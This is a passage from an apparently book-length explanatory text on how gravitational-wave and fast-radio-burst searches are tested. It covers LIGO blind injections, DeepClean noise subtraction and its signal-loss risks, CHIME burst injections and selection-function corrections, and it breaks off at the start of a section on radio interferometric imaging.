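In a blind injection, a few members of a collaboration secretly add a fake signal, and the analysts know only that this might happen. On 16 September 2010 the LIGO and Virgo mirrors moved as if a neutron star had spiraled into a black hole. The analysts noticed the signal within minutes and alerted telescopes. They calculated that noise would produce a signal like it only once in 7,000 years, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. On 14 March 2011 they opened an envelope and learned that the signal was an injection. The LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind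 injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves* adds that the exercise exposed two errors in the injection software, including one that made the source appear in the wrong part of the sky.

In an earlier exercise, during the run that ended in 2007, a data-quality flag for ground vibrations at Livingston wrongly vetoed a simulated merger signal injected into the data. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) concludes that, had the candidate been real, the analysts would probably have pursued it and ruled out the vibrations as its cause. This is plausible, but the analysts reached that conclusion after learning that the signal was an injection.

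A blind injection tests the people as well as the software, but one or two injections are too few to measure what fraction of signals a search finds. Physicists measure that by adding many simulated signals to the data by computer and counting how many the search recovers. Nitz and colleagues used on the order of a thousand simulated signals to compare PyCBC Live with a slower search of archived data. The live search was 87% as sensitive as the slower one to neutron-star mergers, with an uncertainty of 5 percentage points, and about equally sensitive to black-hole mergers.

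Essick, Coughlin and colleagues used more than 433 million simulated signals for the first part of the fourth run alone. That many are useful because most randomly generated mergers are too distant to detect, and physicists need enough detectable ones at every combination of masses and spins. Radio astronomers also test their searches with injected signals. However, the method measures losses only for signals that researchers can simulate. Adding signals to stored data also would not have revealed that Virgo's live data were failing to arrive.

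An injection can also be mistaken for a real signal if nobody lists it. When Fong and colleagues searched LIGO's archive with GstLAL, a modern search program, they found what looked like a neutron-star merger from 5 June 2007. The programs used in 2007 could not have found it, because they required two detectors and only Livingston was running. GstLAL estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate less than once in a billion years. But archived commands to the detector's mirrors showed that somebody had injected the signal without listing it.

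### Automated vetting of candidates

After a search reports a candidate, people check whether the detectors were working properly. They may confirm the candidate, warn astronomers about the data or retract it. In the third observing run, this took at least 20 minutes. Davis, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid data quality investigations of gravitational-wave events*, tested software that aims to return its main results within five minutes. Some of its checks look for glitches in the strain, and one of these uses a neural network. Others use witness channels, which are sensors that record a source of noise but not the signal. In 2019, people needed several days to trace one false candidate to a faulty component. The software can now find that connection within five minutes of receiving the data.

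The test used 79 candidates from the third run. Davis and colleagues examined each detector separately, which gave 204 cases after they excluded detectors that were off. They had judged 52 of these to have a problem, and the software flagged 50, or 96%. It also flagged 37 of the 152 cases they considered clean, a false-alarm rate of 24%. Stricter settings lower the false-alarm rate but miss more problems, and at a rate of 10% the software finds fewer than 75% of them.

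False flags are more likely when the software assesses a whole candidate, because a flag on any one detector flags the candidate. If each clean detector has a 76% chance of passing, independently of the others, three will all pass only 44% of the time. The measured pass rate for clean candidates was 41%. The software flagged every candidate that had a problem, but there were only about 33, so the true miss rate could still be several percent.

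The human judgments are also an imperfect standard. Davis and colleagues vetted all the candidates again because the original decisions were inconsistent, and they acknowledge that other experts might disagree with some of the new decisions. The 96% therefore measures agreement with one group of experts.

Davis and colleagues also considered letting the software approve candidates without flags and sending the rest to people. People would then not have to review about 24% of candidates, and they would overrule 45% of the flags. This division seems reasonable on the evidence so far. Automatic retraction would be much riskier, because a real signal can arrive during a glitch. Of 74 events from the third run, 18 had data-quality problems. The software can flag such a problem but cannot determine whether it calls for a warning or a retraction. GW170817 would have deserved a flag, so a system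 that retracted every flagged candidate would have rejected it.

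## Learned noise subtraction in gravitational-wave detectors

Gating suits noise that comes in short bursts, like the glitch that hid the 2017 merger at Livingston. Other noise is constant, such as the hum that the electricity supply adds to the strain at 60 cycles a second (60 Hz) at the LIGO sites and at 50 Hz at Virgo. Gating a constant hum would remove all the data, so the observatories estimate the hum and subtract the estimate.

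The estimate comes from witness channels, which also help in vetting candidates. A conventional method, the Wiener filter, adds up filtered copies of the witness channels so that the sum matches the noise as closely as possible. This works if each source adds to the strain separately, but it fails when two sources multiply. Suppose the system that aligns the mirrors makes the hum rise and fall once every two seconds. The varying part of the hum is then

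cos(2π × 60t) × cos(2π × 0.5t) = ½ cos(2π × 59.5t) + ½ cos(2π × 60.5t)

The strain now contains tones at 59.5 and 60.5 Hz, called sidebands. Neither witness channel contains them, so no weighted sum of the two channels can reproduce them.

### How DeepClean predicts the noise

*Noise Reduction in Gravitational-wave Data via Deep Learning* (Ormiston, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepClean, a neural network that can learn such combinations. It takes in the witness channels in overlapping 8-second segments, compresses them through several layers, and expands the result into a prediction of the noise. A program then subtracts the prediction from the strain. The network is shaped like an autoencoder, as are the models in the CMS triggers, but it doesn't reconstruct its own input. It uses the strain only as a training target, not as an input.

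A filter restricts DeepClean's prediction to the frequencies that physicists want to clean, such as 55 to 65 Hz, so the subtraction doesn't change the strain at other frequencies. DeepClean is also fast enough for live use. In *Demonstration of Machine Learning-assisted real-time noise regression in gravitational wave detectors*, Saleem, Gunny and colleagues (2023) produced cleaned strain within one or two seconds. Much of that delay came from waiting for an extra second of data, because the predictions are poor at the edges of a segment.

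For noise that simply adds up, the network has little advantage over a Wiener filter. Ormiston and colleagues tried it on Hanford data from the second observing run, when fluctuations in the laser beam were a large source of noise. It raised the detector's range, the average distance at which it could detect a neutron-star merger, by about 20%, but a Wiener filter matched this to within 1% or 2%. The network is better at removing sidebands. Kiendrebeogo, Saleem and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Non-Linear Noise Regression in the Virgo Detector*, trained one version of DeepClean normally and another without the functions that let it combine inputs nonlinearly. Both removed a peak at 150 Hz, but only the normal version removed the sidebands around it.

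### Why training gains nothing by removing the signal

Ormiston and colleagues argue that subtracting a combination of witness signals "cannot fundamentally alter any present astrophysical signals". A short calculation shows what this depends on. Let the strain be h = s + n, where s is the signal and n the noise, and let f(w) be the prediction from the witness channels w. The strain left after subtraction is s + n − f(w), and the average of its square is

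E[s²] + E[(n − f(w))²] + 2 × E[s × (n − f(w))]

where E denotes an average. Training tries to make this total small. It can't change the first term, which depends only on the signal. The second term is the leftover noise, which training is meant to reduce. Training could gain by removing the signal only through the last term, the cross term. If the signal averages to zero and is independent of both the noise and the witnesses, the cross term is

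2 × E[s] × E[n − f(w)] = 0

Both conditions are reasonable. A gravitational wave alternately stretches and squeezes, so it averages to about zero, and a merger in a distant galaxy is unrelated to the power supply in Louisiana. DeepClean's actual training target combines the mean square with a comparison of the spectrum before and after cleaning, but the same reasoning applies at each frequency.

Giving the network the strain as an input would remove this protection, because the network could then bring the total to zero by predicting h itself. That would delete the signal along with the noise.

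### Leaks, overfitting and drift

The argument fails if a witness channel picks up the signal. Suppose a channel records n + 0.05s, and the network has learned to predict the noise by copying that channel. The subtraction leaves

s + n − (n + 0.05s) = 0.95s

so the noise is gone, but so is 5% of the signal. This can happen even if the training data contained no signals at all.

Overfitting is a danger because the cross term is zero only on average. In a short stretch of data, some combination of witnesses will resemble the signal by chance. If an analyst fits a weighted sum of 100 unrelated channels to 1,000 independent measurements, the fit removes about 10% of the power of anything in the strain, including the signal. With 100,000 measurements, it removes about 0.1%. A neural network usually has many more parameters than a weighted sum, so it can fit more by chance.

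On new data, a chance fit no longer matches the signal and only adds noise. Ormiston and colleagues therefore clean different data from those they train on, and they stop training when further improvement on the training data worsens the results on other data. Longer stretches of training data also help. At Virgo, Kiendrebeogo and colleagues got better results from 4,096 seconds than from 1,024 or 2,048. They suspect that with the shorter stretches, the network overfit periods when some sensors had stopped recording properly.

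Detector conditions also change after a model is trained. Saleem and colleagues trained a new model at the start of each uninterrupted stretch of data over 20 days. On Hanford data from day 1, models from the first three days cut the noise around 60 Hz to less than 60% of its original amplitude, but models from day 20 left more than 60%. Results at Livingston changed little. The Virgo team had to retrain about every 28 hours. A badly outdated model could subtract the wrong noise and make the strain data noisier, which may hide a signal without removing it.

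### Veto safety

Physicists test whether gravitational-wave signals leak into witness channels by moving the detector's mirrors. A photon calibrator pushes on a mirror with laser light, which changes the measured strain much as a gravitational wave would. If a witness channel also responds, they class it as unsafe. They call the absence of such leaks "veto safety" because it matters most for vetoes, which reject data whenever a certain sensor is disturbed. If gravitational waves disturb that sensor, the veto will reject real signals. Subtraction with an unsafe channel may remove only part of the signal.

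*LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts of the Fourth Observing Run* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) describes routine tests between April 2024 and January 2025 that imitated short bursts of gravitational waves and checked about 5,000 channels for a response. The tests found no significant change in which channels were safe. LIGO records around 200,000 auxiliary channels per detector, and the tests cover only those sampled more than 16 times a second. Some of the witness channels used to subtract the 60 Hz hum are slower than that. This probably matters little, because a sensor that takes 10 readings a second can't follow a signal at 60 Hz.

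The test is necessary because witnesses are usually chosen by their coherence with the strain. Coherence measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently two channels vary together at a given frequency. Kiendrebeogo and colleagues selected channels whose coherence with the strain was above 0.5 on at least five occasions. A channel that has picked up the strain itself also has high coherence with it, so this method can't distinguish such a channel from a useful witness.

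LIGO also runs a check almost all the time. It continuously moves its mirrors by tiny amounts to imitate the waves from 18 spinning neutron stars, at frequencies from 12 to 3,000 Hz. Analysts can use these imitated signals to measure directly whether noise subtraction weakens such waves (*Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA*, 2026). Because the mirrors physically move, a leak into a witness channel would affect the imitated signals in the same way as real ones.

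### Tests with simulated mergers

The published tests of DeepClean instead add simulated signals to the strain by computer. The witness channels stay unchanged, so a network trained beforehand makes the same prediction with or without the signal and leaves the signal intact even if one of its witnesses is unsafe. These tests therefore cannot reveal an unsafe witness. They can still show whether cleaning reduces the noise and, if the network trains on data that already contain the simulated signals, whether overfitting removes them.

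The largest test measured DeepClean's effect on a search for mergers. Saleem and colleagues ran the GstLAL search twice on about 20 days of LIGO data from September 2019, once on the official strain, which the observatories had already cleaned by another method, and once on strain that DeepClean had cleaned around 60 Hz. They added 54,000 simulated black-hole mergers to each version, one every 32 seconds. GstLAL found more of them in DeepClean's version at false-alarm rates between two a day and one per 100 years, but slightly fewer at stricter thresholds. They suspect this is because DeepClean removes quiet noise but leaves loud glitches, which changes GstLAL's estimate of how often noise produces a very strong candidate, but they did not test this explanation. They also seem to have added the mergers after the cleaning, in which case the comparison shows the effect of changing the noise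 but not whether DeepClean damages signals.

In a separate test, Saleem and colleagues added simulated signals to the data before cleaning it. They chose 258 black-hole mergers whose final orbits produce waves near 60 Hz, where any damage from DeepClean would be greatest. Of these, 84 were strong enough in both detectors to use, but the researchers left out six because cleaning had made the data noisier. For the other 78, they could estimate the masses, distance and other properties as reliably after cleaning as before. In one example, the estimates also stayed consistent when the network had trained on data containing simulated signals.

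Leaving out the six failures makes DeepClean look somewhat safer than it would be if nobody checked its output. Saleem and colleagues recommend that a live system return to the original strain whenever cleaning adds noise. This would catch an outdated model but not one that removed part of a signal, because removing signal also makes the strain quieter.

The Virgo study used 66 hours of data from February 2020 and 225 witness channels, in 13 frequency bands between 15 and 415 Hz. Cleaning raised the detector's range by up to 2.5%, which corresponds to about 8% more volume in which to find mergers. Kiendrebeogo and colleagues then added 128 simulated black-hole mergers to one 4,096-second stretch of data. They estimated one property at a time and held the others at their true values, so that errors in other properties would not hide a small distortion. If the estimates are reliable, a 90%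 interval should contain the true value for 90% of the signals, and the same should hold for other percentages. With the uncleaned data, the results deviated so far from this that the probability of such large deviations by chance was about 3 in 100 trillion. With the cleaned data it was 2%, which is much better but still not a perfect match.

They also estimated all 15 properties together for 60 of the signals. The results for masses and spins were about as good after cleaning as before, but 60 signals are only enough to detect a fairly large bias. Without any bias, about 54 of the 60 true values for a given property should fall within the 90% intervals, with a standard deviation of 2.3, so a count of 51 would not be surprising.

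In a larger set of 3,200 signals, the signal-to-noise ratio rose by an average of 1.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points. The paper reports that the ratio rose by more than 1% for 71.3% of signals, fell by more than 1% for 28.5%, and changed by less than 1% for only 0.2%. These figures are hard to reconcile with the average and spread, which would put nearly a fifth of the signals within 1% of no change. Both sets of figures imply that a sizable minority became harder to detect. Changing the noise underneath a signal can also lower the ratio, so DeepClean did not necessarily remove part of these signals.

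### What LIGO and Virgo use

For most of the fourth run, the official data came from methods other than DeepClean. LIGO first removed the power-line hum and the calibration lines, steady tones that physicists add to calibrate the detector. It then removed noise spread over wider frequency bands with a method called NonSENS. *Applications of machine learning in gravitational wave research with current interferometric detectors* (2024) classes NonSENS as a deep neural network, but Ormiston and colleagues, who compared DeepClean with it, describe it as an adaptive linear filter that other channels modulate. According to *Calibration of the AdvancedVirgo+ Gravitational Wave Detector and Reconstruction of the Detector Strain* (2026), Virgo used a linear method with just two witness channels and gained about 1% in range.

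DeepClean seems to have entered service late in the run, which ended in November 2025. *Mitigation of Incoherent Spectral Lines via Adaptive Coherence Analysis for Continuous Gravitational-Wave Searches* (2026) mentions that it was deployed in that period and developed into an automated version called Coherence DeepClean.

LIGO keeps the uncleaned strain and publishes it with two cleaned versions, one with the steady tones removed and one with the wider noise removed as well. It also publishes the witness channels it used, so outsiders can repeat the subtraction. Virgo's public release for the fourth run contains only cleaned strain, but the 2025 study started from Virgo's uncleaned data from the third run, so Virgo had kept those data too.

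From 3 September to 14 November 2024, the subtraction of the 60 Hz hum did not work as intended at either LIGO site. The collaboration later used the archive to regenerate the strain for those ten weeks without that step. *Toward Low-Latency, High-Fidelity Calibration of the LIGO Detectors with Enhanced Monitoring Tools* (2025) describes another fault, over-subtraction, which introduced errors near the calibration lines. The software estimates the strength of each line from a running median of recent data. With a short window, the estimate probably follows random noise near the line and removes some of that noise too, much as a network overfits a small training set. The software now switches between windows of 128 and 4,096 seconds, depending on whether the line is really changing.

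Neither fault involved a neural network, and LIGO could correct both before releasing the final data. But the live searches use the cleaned strain, so a faulty subtraction could delay an alert, as automatic glitch removal did in 2017.

### Denoisers that take the strain as input

Some networks work on the strain itself and try to recover the signal from it. They need no witness channels, so they can also deal with noise that no sensor records. But they can't learn by minimizing what is left over, because that would delete everything. Researchers usually train such a network on simulated signals in noise, where they know the right answer s, and minimize the average of (s − g(h))², where g(h) is the network's output. The best possible output is

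g(h) = E[s | h]

which is the average of the training signals, each weighted by its probability given the data.

This average depends on how common signals were in training. Suppose half the training examples contained a merger of one particular shape and half contained only noise. If some new data are 10 times as likely with the merger as without it, the network will return the merger at 10/11, or 91%, of full strength. But if only one segment of real data in 10,000 contains such a merger, the probability that these data contain one is about 0.1%, so the network has almost certainly turned a chance fluctuation into a nearly complete signal. The network can also remove most of a real signal. If noise partly disguises a faint merger, so that the data are only a quarter as likely with the merger as without it, the output will have 20% of the merger's true strength.

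Even an ideal network averages only over signals like those in its training set, so given an unfamiliar signal, it would return a mixture of familiar ones or almost nothing. A real network only approximates this average and may do better or worse on unfamiliar data, but its training gives no assurance either way. Some networks, such as *DeepExtractor* (2025), reconstruct glitches as well as signals. Training on a wider variety of shapes should help, but it can't cover sources nobody has thought of. Learned image reconstruction in radio astronomy carries a similar risk.

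To expose this weakness, researchers would need to test a denoiser on kinds of signal left out of its training, because more signals from the same simulations won't reveal it. They would also need to give it pure noise and count the signals it returns. If someone has kept the original strain, they can subtract the denoiser's output from it and check the remainder for traces of the signal.

LIGO and Virgo do routinely use one program that works on the strain, BayesWave, which removed the glitch from GW170817. Between April 2024 and January 2025, 23 of their more significant candidates needed this treatment. Analysts applied it to one event at a time, within a chosen range of times and frequencies, and only after a search had found the candidate. A mistake at that stage could distort the estimated masses but not make the search miss the merger.

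## Fast radio burst searches and the bursts they miss

LIGO and Virgo can undo a faulty subtraction because they keep the original strain. Telescopes that search for fast radio bursts produce too much data to keep. CHIME, a Canadian telescope that has detected thousands of these bursts, feeds about 1.5 petabytes a day into its search, more than 100,000 times the main output of a gravitational-wave detector. It overwrites almost all of this within minutes. Astronomers therefore rely on injections of simulated bursts to learn which bursts they lose.

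### Dispersion, scattering and interference

A fast radio burst (FRB) is a flash of radio waves from outside our galaxy that usually lasts a few milliseconds. Astronomers discovered the first one in 2007, in archived data from the Parkes telescope in Australia. Neutron stars probably produce many of them, but there may be other sources.

On its way to Earth, a burst passes through thin gas whose free electrons slow low frequencies more than high ones, so the high frequencies arrive first. Astronomers call this dispersion. The delay between two frequencies f₁ and f₂, in gigahertz (GHz), is

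delay = 4.15 milliseconds × DM × (1/f₁² − 1/f₂²)

where the dispersion measure, DM, reflects how many free electrons lie along the path. CHIME observes from 0.4 to 0.8 GHz, so a burst with a DM of 500 takes almost 10 seconds to sweep through its band, even if it lasts only a millisecond at each frequency.

Search software shifts the frequency channels to cancel this delay and then adds them up. The DM isn't known in advance, so the software tries many values. At a wrong value, the burst stays smeared out and may disappear in the noise. The DM is also a clue to the source's distance. If it is higher than the Milky Way's gas could produce in that direction, the source is probably in another galaxy.

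Gas can also scatter a burst by sending part of the signal along longer paths. That part arrives late and gives the burst a tail. Halving the frequency typically makes the tail 16 times as long, so a burst that is narrow at high frequencies may be wide at the lower frequencies CHIME observes.

Human-made radio-frequency interference (RFI) can be just as brief and bright. Mobile phones are a common source. Most RFI is not dispersed, but a single strong burst can produce matches over a wide range of DMs. At Parkes, some signals that looked like FRBs turned out to come from near the telescope. Aircraft passing over CHIME reflect signals from the ground into its field of view for several minutes, which produces many wide events.

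### What CHIME keeps and what it overwrites

CHIME has four fixed reflectors, each 100 meters long, near Penticton in British Columbia. It scans the sky as the Earth turns. Amiri, Bandura and colleagues (2018), in *The CHIME Fast Radio Burst Project*, describe how the data pass through several stages:

1. Processors combine the antenna signals into 1,024 beams, each covering a small patch of sky. They divide every beam into 16,384 frequency channels and measure each channel about 1,000 times a second.
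2. Software removes obvious interference by cutting out extreme values and flattening slow trends.
3. A program called bonsai searches each beam for dispersed bursts. It calculates about 100 billion signal-to-noise ratios a second and passes on peaks above a threshold, originally 10.
4. A learned classifier examines the signal-to-noise ratios around each peak. A real burst fades as the trial DM moves away from the right value, whereas interference often forms a streak across many DMs.
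5. A second learned classifier compares neighboring beams. A distant source is in focus and appears strongly in only a few of them, but nearby interference usually spreads over many.
6. The system compares the remaining candidates with known pulsars and with the highest DM the Milky Way could produce, and then decides what to save.

Meanwhile, the data stay in memory. The 2018 design held the latest minute at full resolution and several earlier minutes at coarser resolution, because a burst with the highest DM in the search takes about 250 seconds to cross the band. New data continually overwrite the old. A separate buffer, initially 20 seconds long, held the raw antenna voltages, which astronomers can use to locate a burst more precisely.

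| Signal | Short description | Beam data | Antenna voltages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the search threshold | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Candidate classified as interference | Kept | Lost | Lost |
| Candidate from outside the galaxy | Kept | Kept | Kept only if bright |

The short description, or header, includes the candidate's time, position, DM and signal-to-noise ratios. CHIME keeps the headers of rejected candidates so that the team can reclassify the candidates or retrain the classifiers. But a header is not enough to confirm that a rejected candidate was a real burst. *The Second CHIME/FRB Catalog of Fast Radio Bursts* (Abbott, Andersen and colleagues, 2026) leaves out about 1% of candidates because an error kept CHIME from saving the beam data needed to confirm them.

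Two people inspect the saved data for every candidate before it enters the catalog. They disagreed about 187 candidates, and more experienced colleagues accepted 97 of those. Nobody can inspect candidates whose data were not saved, but from October 2020 to January 2022 CHIME also saved candidates just below its usual threshold, with signal-to-noise ratios between 7.5 and 8.5. At least 15 volunteers classified each one. Experts reviewed those that 13 or more volunteers considered real, and confirmed 57 bursts.

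### How CHIME injects synthetic bursts

Merryfield, Tendulkar and colleagues (2022), in *An Injection System for the CHIME/FRB Experiment*, describe how the team tests the search:

1. Software chooses the properties of a synthetic burst and calculates how it would look to CHIME, including its dispersion, its scattering and the telescope's uneven sensitivity across the sky.
2. One of the 128 computers that run the search receives a live copy of the data from four beams. The team picked the computer that normally handles the least sensitive beams, which go unsearched in the meantime.
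3. After several minutes, when bonsai's estimate of the noise has settled, the system adds synthetic bursts to the copy.
4. The copy, complete with real interference, goes through the same search and classifiers as the original. Altered beam numbers prevent anyone from mistaking an injection for a real burst, a risk with the unlisted injection in LIGO's 2007 data.
5. If a candidate appears within half a second of the expected time and has nearly the right DM, the system records the injection as found. If none appears before a time limit, it records a miss.

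The synthetic bursts can't spoil real ones, because they exist only in the copy. But they are added after CHIME has formed its beams, so they can't reveal a fault in that step.

### Why CHIME loses wide bursts

Between 14 August and 22 September 2020, the team injected about 85,000 bursts, and the search found about 30,000, or 35%. The team chose the mix and included many faint bursts, so CHIME may not find the same share of real ones. The useful result is how the fraction found varied with the properties of the bursts.

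Among bursts of equal fluence (the total energy received per unit area), the fraction found fell steadily as bursts got wider but hardly depended on DM. The catalog's shortage of bursts with very high DMs is therefore probably real, and Merryfield and colleagues suggest that such bursts are fainter.

Some of the loss with width is unavoidable. For all but the narrowest bursts, the signal-to-noise ratio is roughly proportional to

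fluence / √width

so spreading the same energy over 16 times as long cuts the ratio to a quarter. The early removal of interference also takes away part of some bright, wide bursts, especially those with low DMs.

The learned classifiers added a further loss that better training could have prevented. They labeled about 75% of the injected bursts in bonsai's widest category, roughly 16 to 47 milliseconds, as interference, but a much smaller share in every narrower category. Merryfield and colleagues trace most of this to the training data. Its real signals were mainly pulsar pulses, which are usually narrow, while much of its interference came from aircraft and was very wide. The classifiers had learned to treat width as a sign of interference, much as LHCb's topological trigger had learned to penalize long lifetimes.

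Candidates with a signal-to-noise ratio above 100 pass regardless of the classifier's grade, which limited the damage. The team concluded that it could retrain the classifiers to keep more wide bursts, and planned to do so. Another set of injections in September 2025 still showed a severe loss of highly scattered bursts.

### The Molonglo test

An earlier test at the Molonglo telescope, near Canberra, had seemed to show a more alarming problem. *Five new real-time detections of Fast Radio Bursts with UTMOST* (2019) reports that the search found about 90% of some 2,000 synthetic bursts, with no obvious pattern among the misses. Any search will miss some faint bursts, but many of the bursts missed in this test had signal-to-noise ratios above 40, more than four times the detection threshold of 9.

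Keane and Walker (2019), in *Fast Radio Burst Injection Tests*, investigated the misses and found several causes:

- Many of the bursts were on the schedule, but the telescope was not observing as planned when they were due. No software ever searched for them.
- The test did not count a detection if its DM differed too much from the injected value. This rule excluded the brightest injection of all, which the search had found easily.
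- The synthetic bursts were bell-shaped, but the search looked for flat-topped ones and so could recover at most 87% of their signal-to-noise ratio. A burst needed an injected ratio of about 10.4 to reach the threshold, and noise could hide one that was slightly stronger.
- Of the ten strongest misses that remained, eight coincided with strong interference.

One of the last two probably fell in a dip in the noise. The other had a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 and was plain to see in the data. The search missed it because the software read data in blocks and, if the last block was incomplete, discarded it without searching it or giving a warning. Keane and Walker could find such causes because Molonglo had kept about three seconds of data around each injection.

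Keane and Walker conclude that "there is no need to be alarmed". That is a reasonable response to the 10% figure, since many of the supposed misses were mistakes in the test. But Molonglo could also have lost real bursts to interference and discarded blocks, and there was no list of those bursts to check against. Keane and Walker also think it plausible that improvised filters at several telescopes have removed real signals.

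Gupta, Flynn and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating fast transient detection pipeline efficiencies at UTMOST*, then injected 20,000 bursts with a broader range of properties. The search found more than 90% of those with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 9 and a width of up to about 20 milliseconds, whatever their DM. Wider bursts were increasingly hard for the learned classifier to recognize, a weakness the smaller test had not revealed. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Like CHIME's classifiers, it was trained on pulsar pulses, which may explain why it had the same weakness.

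### Correcting a catalog for missed bursts

Injections tell astronomers the selection function, S, which is the probability that a search will find a burst with given properties. They can then correct the catalog much as physicists correct for a trigger's efficiency, by counting each burst they found as 1/S bursts. In an invented example, the efficiency depends on width:

| Width | Bursts found | Efficiency | Estimated total |
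|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 450 | 90% | 500 |
| Medium | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| Wide | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Very wide | 0 | 0% | Unknown |

Wide bursts make up less than 2% of the bursts found but an eighth of the estimated total for the first three rows. Their estimate is also the least certain, because a count of 10 has a statistical uncertainty of about 3, which the correction increases to about 30.

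Astronomers can't infer how many very wide bursts there were from finding none, because the search's efficiency for them is zero. When the efficiency is above zero, finding none can limit how many there were. For example, if the search had found no wide bursts at 10% efficiency, there would probably have been fewer than 30, because 30 bursts would give 3 finds on average and only a 5% chance of finding none.

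*Debiasing the Observed Fast Radio Burst Population with the CHIME/FRB Selection Function* (McGregor, Hessels and colleagues, June 2026) applies this kind of correction to the second CHIME catalog, which lists 4,539 bursts from 3,641 sources, recorded between July 2018 and September 2023. To measure the selection function, the team injected 587,367 bursts over five days in September 2025, and the search found 130,763 of them.

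As a precaution, the team stopped saving burst data during the injection run. CHIME detects about 1,000 bursts a year, so it may have lost the data from about a dozen real ones.

McGregor and colleagues fitted the results with a logistic regression:

ln(S / (1 − S)) = a polynomial in fluence, DM, width and scattering time

The polynomial has 70 terms, including products of the four properties, so it can represent cases where, for example, the effect of scattering depends on a burst's width. The correction for the first catalog treated each property's effect as independent of the others.

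Where the efficiency is very low, a few bursts can dominate the estimate. McGregor and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

where each weight is 1/S, adjusted for how close the burst is to the scattering time in question. Suppose ten bursts have a weight of 1 and another, found at 1% efficiency, has a weight of 100. The effective sample size is 110² / 10,010, or about 1.2, so the eleven bursts are worth little more than one.

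They therefore trust the corrected distribution only where no single burst contributes more than about 12% of the estimate. By this standard, it is reliable up to scattering times of about 30 milliseconds at 0.6 GHz, compared with 10 milliseconds for the first catalog. They also use only bursts with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 12, partly because human reviewers may miss fainter bursts and the injections do not test for this. After this and other cuts, 1,079 bursts remain.

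The correction shows that the raw catalog contains few highly scattered bursts mainly because CHIME misses them. When bursts are grouped by scattering time on a logarithmic scale, their true numbers seem to stay level or decline slightly toward longer times, although a slight rise is possible. The corrected distribution also resembles the one found by the Australian telescope ASKAP, which observes at higher frequencies, where scattering affects bursts less. McGregor and colleagues take this as a sign that no large additional population is missing. The resemblance is some evidence for that, but the ASKAP numbers are uncorrected, and its search may miss scattered bursts too.

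### Longer bursts and CHIME/Slow

A more direct check is to search the same data with different software. CHIME normally overwrites its data, but it stored a compressed copy from some of its beams for a pulsar project during parts of December 2022 to February 2023. In *CHIME/Slow overview and pilot survey*, Mate, Luke and colleagues (2026) searched 17 days of this copy with CHIME/Slow, a system for finding bursts lasting 16 milliseconds to 5 seconds.

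They found nine bursts. Eight came from one very active source, and the standard CHIME search had missed two of those. The ninth came from a new source and was among the most scattered CHIME had detected. The standard search had caught it only at the edge of neighboring beams, where less of its frequency range was visible and the burst looked narrower.

All nine had widths and scattering times below 100 milliseconds, the nominal limit of the standard search. The pilot therefore found no bursts lasting around a second, but it confirmed that the standard search misses bursts it was supposed to cover. From the one new source, Mate and colleagues estimate that between 184 and 4,556 bursts in CHIME/Slow's range reach the Earth every day. This estimate is consistent with the rates from other surveys, but too uncertain to show how many wide bursts those surveys miss.

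CHIME/Slow has its own learned classifier, which nobody had yet trained on CHIME data. In tests with about 30,000 synthetic bursts, the system found roughly 80% of those above its threshold. The team measured this before the classification step, so the complete system may miss more. CHIME/Slow has been searching about 300 of CHIME's 1,024 beams live since October 2025.

The DSA-110 telescope in California looks for even longer bursts, from 0.13 to 161 seconds. Sherman, Kosogorov and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Synoptic Array Science*, estimate that its search detects 90% of bursts only at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25, although the nominal threshold is 6. When run live, the search also skips some shorter burst durations to make time for longer ones. Its classifier was trained on simulated sources and interference, and on real observations of interference and a single pulsar, so it may also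 misclassify unfamiliar bursts.

### A pulsar mistaken for a burst

CHIME/Slow also helped expose a signal that had been wrongly accepted as a fast radio burst. On 21 December 2019, CHIME detected a signal about three seconds long with at least nine peaks, spaced at multiples of 217 milliseconds. Its measured DM was four times what the Milky Way could produce in that direction. In 2022 the CHIME team reported it as FRB 20191221A, the only known burst with such regularly spaced peaks. Andersen, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *A series of unfortunate events*, explain that it was really a few pulses from PSR J0248+6021, a known pulsar in our own galaxy.

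Heavy rain had soaked some of CHIME's antennas that day. The team was testing a new interference filter on the data used for calibration, and the wet antennas caused the filter to reject the upper part of the frequency band for several hours. The calibration software probably used old data instead. As a result, the beams pointed about 20 degrees away from their intended positions at frequencies above roughly 0.6 GHz.

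The team noticed the bad calibration within hours and replaced it, but did not realize that it had shifted the beams, so nobody marked the events from those hours as suspect. CHIME continually monitors known pulsars to check its data, but most are brighter at low frequencies, where the beams still pointed correctly. PSR J0248+6021 has an unusually high DM because it lies behind dense gas. The wrong position had less gas in front of it, so the same DM seemed to place the pulsar far outside the galaxy.

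Two later findings raised suspicion. CHIME/Slow detected pulses from the pulsar that looked very similar to FRB 20191221A, with the same period and DM but a position about 20 degrees away. Astronomers preparing another catalog also found what seemed to be two identical bursts from the same day, again about 20 degrees apart. CHIME had saved the antenna voltages for that pair, and when the team formed the beams again with a good calibration, one burst disappeared.

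Andersen and colleagues then checked the calibration for every FRB that CHIME had published. Only one other day had a similarly large error, and CHIME had detected no bursts that day. The team is retracting the 2022 paper and will apply the check to future detections.

They could correct the mistake because CHIME saves the data for signals it accepts. The same fault could have shifted a real burst's estimated position toward the plane of the Milky Way, where the gas could account for its DM. CHIME would then have classified the burst as a pulsar in our galaxy and, unless it was bright, overwritten its data.

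## Radio telescopes that keep images and delete the measurements behind them

CHIME overwrites data in which its software finds no burst, but telescopes that map the sky are meant to produce an image of every patch they observe. The measurements behind an image can take up thousands of times more space than the image. Two observatories under construction therefore plan to make images automatically and delete the measurements, much as LHCb keeps its reconstruction and deletes the raw data. The Deep Synoptic Array (DSA) in Nevada will do this while it observes. The Square Kilometre Array (SKA), in Australia and South Africa, will usually do it within days or weeks.

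### From pairs of dishes to an image

For every pair of dishes in an array, a processor multiplies the two signals and averages the product over about a second. The result is a complex number called a visibility:

V₁₂ = average of (v₁ × v₂*)

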